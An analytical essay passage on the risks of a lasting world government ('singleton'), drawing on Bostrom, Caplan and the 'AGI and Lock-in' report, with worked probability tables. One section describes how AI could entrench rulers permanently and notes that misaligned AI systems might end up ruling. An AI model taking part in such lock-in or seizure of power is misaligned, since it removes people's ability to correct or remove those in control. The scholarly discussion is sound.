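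The announcement mentions no power to inspect a country that refuses or to punish one that cheats. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. Most countries do not belong to the G20, and its declarations do not bind its members. The compact might still be useful, and it fits Bostrom's advice to start with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. But a great power that believed its security depended on building a dangerous system could decline to sign, and the compact would give the others no way to stop it.

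## The danger of a bad singleton that lasts

An authority strong enough to disarm every nuclear power could also oppress everyone, and no one outside it could intervene. Bostrom recognized this from the start. His 2002 list of existential risks includes two kinds of bad world government. In one, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement dominates the world, uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolts, and permanently stops technological progress. He compared this to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In the other, progress continues, but an intolerant government with mistaken religious or ethical convictions permits only a small part of the good that has become possible. He thought a permanent halt to progress much less likely than sudden extinction, but he gave "substantial probability" to the group of dangers that includes the intolerant government.

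These governments count as existential risks because of how long they last. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. An early version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who set a slightly different test. For Ord, even a dystopia that eventually ends is an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all good futures, so that extinction or collapse is much more likely afterward than it was before. A regime that kept humanity poor and confined to Earth until an asteroid killed everyone would meet this test.

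### How other countries limit the damage

When one state goes wrong, the rest of the world can limit the harm. *What is a Singleton?* lists several ways this happens. Rivals may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, and inventions made elsewhere may reach those who stay. More successful societies may also inspire reform or revolution. None of this would happen to a bad singleton, so a whole civilization would fail with it.

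Millions of people left East Germany for the West before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many of those who remained could watch West German television. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, thousands more escaped, and the Wall fell two months later. If the same government had ruled the world, its citizens would have had nowhere to go and no foreign television to watch.

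States also compete in peacetime. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that governments try to attract investment and productive workers, which gives them some reason to adopt better policies. It adds that a world government would have to impose common policies on an extremely diverse population, and that almost any major policy would badly harm some group.

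Outside powers often stop a bad regime late or not at all. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years before Vietnam overthrew them in 1979. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s. A singleton would remove the protection that outside powers sometimes provide, which may be the only protection people under a bad regime have.

Bostrom listed two further drawbacks, which could arise even if a singleton turned out well. Some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and the resulting inefficiency might outweigh the gains from coordination. Trying to create a singleton by force, when others are strong enough to resist, could start the kind of war that the singleton was supposed to prevent. He noted that trying to stop a singleton from forming can be dangerous too.

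### Caplan and the problem of succession

"The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines how long a tyranny could last. Bostrom edited the book with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In extracts on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China did not suffer such a defeat, but the Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China began moving toward a market economy after Mao.

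Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime can last only if it controls who succeeds its leaders. Rival countries make this difficult. To keep up with them, a regime has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government could educate its future leaders without exposing them to any alternative. Caplan therefore thought the great dangers were political movement toward world government and any technology that helped a regime control succession.

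One such technology is genetic testing. In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan quoted a passage from the chapter in which a regime bars people with a genetic tendency toward critical thinking from the ruling party, or breeds loyal citizens in test tubes. Genes predict an individual's politics poorly, so genetic testing alone would miss many skeptics, but a regime could combine it with other methods. If a person needed five promotions to reach the top, and a different test at each one stopped half of the remaining skeptics, only one skeptic in 32 would get through.

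Some evidence suggests that death matters less for ordinary dictators. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found abolishing aging would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first. Succession probably matters most to a regime that has already dealt with its rivals and rebels, as a singleton would have.

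Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if that number falls to one. He admitted that these figures involve guesswork, but the gap between the last two shows how strongly he thought the danger depended on political unification.

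Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he wrote that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". One reader replied that people worried about asteroids were asking only for a few tens of millions of dollars' worth of telescopes and computers. Caplan's warning applies better to dangers that seem to require control over people, such as engineered plagues, than to asteroids.

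The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. For this to happen, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate at least a large part of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. This estimate does not necessarily contradict Caplan's, because the guide is about regimes that last many millennia or forever, whereas Caplan's description would include a regime that fell after 1,001 years.

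History makes even a thousand years look very unlikely. *Quantifying the 'end of history'*, a statistical study of political regimes from 1800 to 2018, estimates a characteristic lifetime of 69 years for autocracies and 244 for democracies. If a regime lasts *L* years on average and is equally likely to end in any year, then

chance of lasting 1,000 years ≈ e^(−1000/*L*)

With *L* at 69, this is about one in two million. But if a world regime were a tenth as likely to end each year as past autocracies, *L* would be 690 and the chance would be about 23%. How long past regimes lasted is therefore a poor guide unless the causes that ended them would still operate.

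### How AI could make rule permanent

Bostrom thought that a singleton might be permanently stable, but he did not explain how its rulers would keep the same goals for thousands of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman tried to explain this by studying lock-in, in which a set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to dislodge. They argued that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though they did not claim that anyone is likely to build such institutions.

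The institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution preserves words, but after its writers die, nobody can ask them what they would have thought of a new technology. An AI system could spend years learning the views of the institution's founders and questioning them about difficult cases. Later generations could consult an exact copy of that system.

Copies can become corrupted, but storing several makes the errors easy to correct. If each of five copies independently has a 1% chance of being wrong about some item, the majority will be wrong only about once in 100,000 cases. Keeping the copies in different places protects them from local disasters, but not from a mistake in the original, which every copy would repeat.

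The institution would also have to keep acting on its goals. AI systems that learn from experience may gradually change their values, as people do. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know. Whoever chooses those facts could influence the answer, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggested informing several copies in different ways and having them discuss the question. A very cautious institution could also forbid any philosophical reasoning that might change its values, or halt technological progress.

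Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its opponents. It would only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an equally strong institution or settling space beyond its reach, not watch everything they did. It could survive a volcanic winter by using energy sources that do not depend on the sun.

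Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman were especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They thought it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless it met aliens. The least certain step is giving AI systems the intended goals and keeping those goals from changing, which they acknowledged nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If a dictator tried and failed, AI systems with unintended goals might rule instead.

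A regime could also become permanent gradually. Its rulers might first aim to secure their power for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for centuries. Opponents might be unable to recognize their last chance to resist when it came.

Lock-in does not require a singleton. A later post from the research group Forethought, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, considers a future in which star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever first received them could then keep them indefinitely, even with no single ruler over them all. A bad initial division of star systems might therefore last as long as a bad world government.

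A reader commenting on another copy of the post objected that anyone who locks in their values will lose to those who can still change. This is a good objection when there are competitors, but a singleton has none that can threaten it, so it does not need to adapt. The same is true of the owner of a star that nobody can capture.

### Safeguards and who controls them

Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. People could then compare them and copy what worked. China did something like this in 1980, when its government opened Shenzhen to foreign investment and market prices, then extended similar policies to other places. The experiment helped correct the country's economic policy but did not give its citizens a way to remove the Communist Party. Internal diversity can protect a singleton from honest mistakes, but it gives much less protection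 from a central authority that wants to end that diversity.

In the comments on Caplan's extracts at Econlib, a reader, Herb Kahler, proposed a planned world government with constitutional limits on its powers. Another reader, James, objected that governments already ignore such limits and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave. Kahler answered that balanced institutions would at least hamper a would-be dictator, and that the dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse.

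German history shows why both have a point. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it, after the police had arrested many opposition members. The constitution's rules for amendment gave the vote a legal form. Foreign armies, not German courts, eventually removed Hitler. But Hitler also blamed foreign powers for Germany's troubles. A world ruler would have to blame people at home instead, which dictators have usually found easy.

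AI might enforce constitutional limits better than judges can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggested that an institution could resist every source of change except some that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, in which case lock-in would protect freedom. However, somebody must decide in advance who may vote and what counts as a fair vote, and a mistake about either could also last. Until 1808, the United States Constitution barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. If a machine had enforced that rule with no expiry date, later generations could not have corrected it.

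Surveillance needs its own limits because a tyrant could inherit a ready-made system, a danger Bostrom called "turnkey totalitarianism" in 2019. The people who build the system take this risk even if they never intend to abuse it, because they cannot choose everyone who will control it after them. His safeguard of requiring several parties' consent helps only if those parties are really independent of each other.

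If each of five guardians has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that all five are corrupt is one in 100,000. If one faction appoints all five, the chance could be close to 10%. Inside a country, foreign governments and journalists may expose such a faction. In a singleton, the guardians and everyone who watches them live under the authority they are supposed to restrain. The guardians would have to stay independent for as long as the surveillance lasted.

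People might also accept a singleton from a careful group to prevent a worse one. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the related point that some stability may be needed to stop bad values from ever becoming permanent. To use invented figures, suppose a reckless project has a 50% chance of forming a singleton if nobody stops it, and that singleton would have an 80% chance of being bad. Doing nothing then carries a 40% chance of a bad singleton. If a careful project could form one first, with only a 10% chance of it being bad, it should do so.

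But the leaders of the reckless project probably consider themselves careful. If the supposedly careful project really has a 50% chance of turning out badly, acting first makes things worse. Two projects that both accept the argument for acting first will also race each other, and each may neglect safety to win. The argument is therefore only as good as the evidence available to outsiders that the project's leaders would use their power well and could be removed if they did not.

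### Catastrophes caused by the authority itself

Bostrom's case for stronger global governance assumes that the authority would prevent more catastrophes than it caused. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* disputes this. It argues that a global surveillance state could do its job only by staying in power, and that the need to stay in power would give it reasons to crush dissent and blame minorities for its failures. The state would also discourage inventions that might enrich a rival group, even if some of them could protect people from future dangers, and it would want the most destructive weapons for itself.

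Totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, perhaps over 100 million by 80,000 Hours' count. A world regime that killed the same share of its people as the Khmer Rouge would kill about two billion, or a quarter of the world's population, well above Bostrom's 15% threshold for the devastation of civilization.

Repression might also produce more people who want to destroy the world. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposed that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of such people. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If Ćirković is right, a harsh surveillance system would have to catch some enemies that it had created. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of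 how common it is. Even in the novel, the scientist's main ally is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism.

The essay's argument is strongest against a state with the High-tech Panopticon and weak limits on its power. It does not show that every singleton would behave this way. Many governments have had a monopoly of force at home for generations without massacring their citizens, and a world authority limited to inspecting weapons would have less need to control what people say or invent. In a comment, the essay's author made the more modest and more defensible point that surveillance helps against an engineered plague only if the people in charge use it to stop the plague and do not cause greater harm afterwards. Vaccines or protective equipment might stop the plague without giving anyone that power.

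### How large a risk is worth taking

Suppose, for illustration, that a world without a singleton has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Suppose also that a singleton would remove this risk entirely, and that a bad singleton would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe. The highest acceptable chance that the singleton is bad is then 9.5% for somebody who looks a century ahead and 63% for somebody who looks a thousand years ahead.

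Each of these assumptions can change. Let *P* be the chance of catastrophe without a singleton, *f* the share of catastrophes it would prevent, *w* the chance that creating it causes a catastrophe, and *s* how bad a bad singleton is compared with the catastrophe. Then

largest acceptable chance of a bad singleton = (*fP* − *w*) / *s*

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Limit over a century | Limit over a thousand years |
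|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 63% |
| The singleton prevents only half of the catastrophes | 4.8% | 32% |
| Treaties would have halved the yearly risk anyway | 4.9% | 39% |
| Creating the singleton has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe | 6.5% | 60% |
| A bad singleton is ten times as bad as the catastrophe | 1% | 6.3% |
| Every year spoiled by either disaster counts equally | 4.8% | 37% |

The last row accounts for timing. A singleton that is bad from the start spoils the whole period, whereas a catastrophe may come after many good years.

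The result depends most on how bad the singleton would be compared with the catastrophe. If civilization could recover from the catastrophe but not from the tyranny, a factor of ten may be too low. If the catastrophe were extinction and the tyranny mild, the factor could be below one. At a factor of one half, the limit would be 19% over a century. Over a thousand years it would exceed 100%, which means that even a singleton certain to be bad would be worth having.

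Caplan's 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism in a world with one country is higher than every figure in the century column, but in the thousand-year column it exceeds only the 6.3%. Two people who accept his estimate could therefore disagree about world government because one cares more about the distant future. His estimate leaves out bad world governments that are not totalitarian or that collapse within a thousand years, so the total chance of a bad singleton would be higher.

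The limits in the table assume that a singleton is good or bad from the start and stays that way, but a good one might turn bad later. Under the original assumptions, a constant risk of this must be below 0.1% a year, however far ahead one looks. A risk of exactly 0.1% a year would add up to 63% over a thousand years and cancel the whole benefit. Few constitutions have lasted long enough to show that they meet this standard.

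People could also wait before forming a singleton. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point to the chance of disaster. If people could use those ten years to reduce the chance of a bad singleton from 20% to 15%, they should wait. But if a reckless project had a 10% chance of forming a bad singleton in the meantime, the delay would add about 11 percentage points of risk and remove only five.
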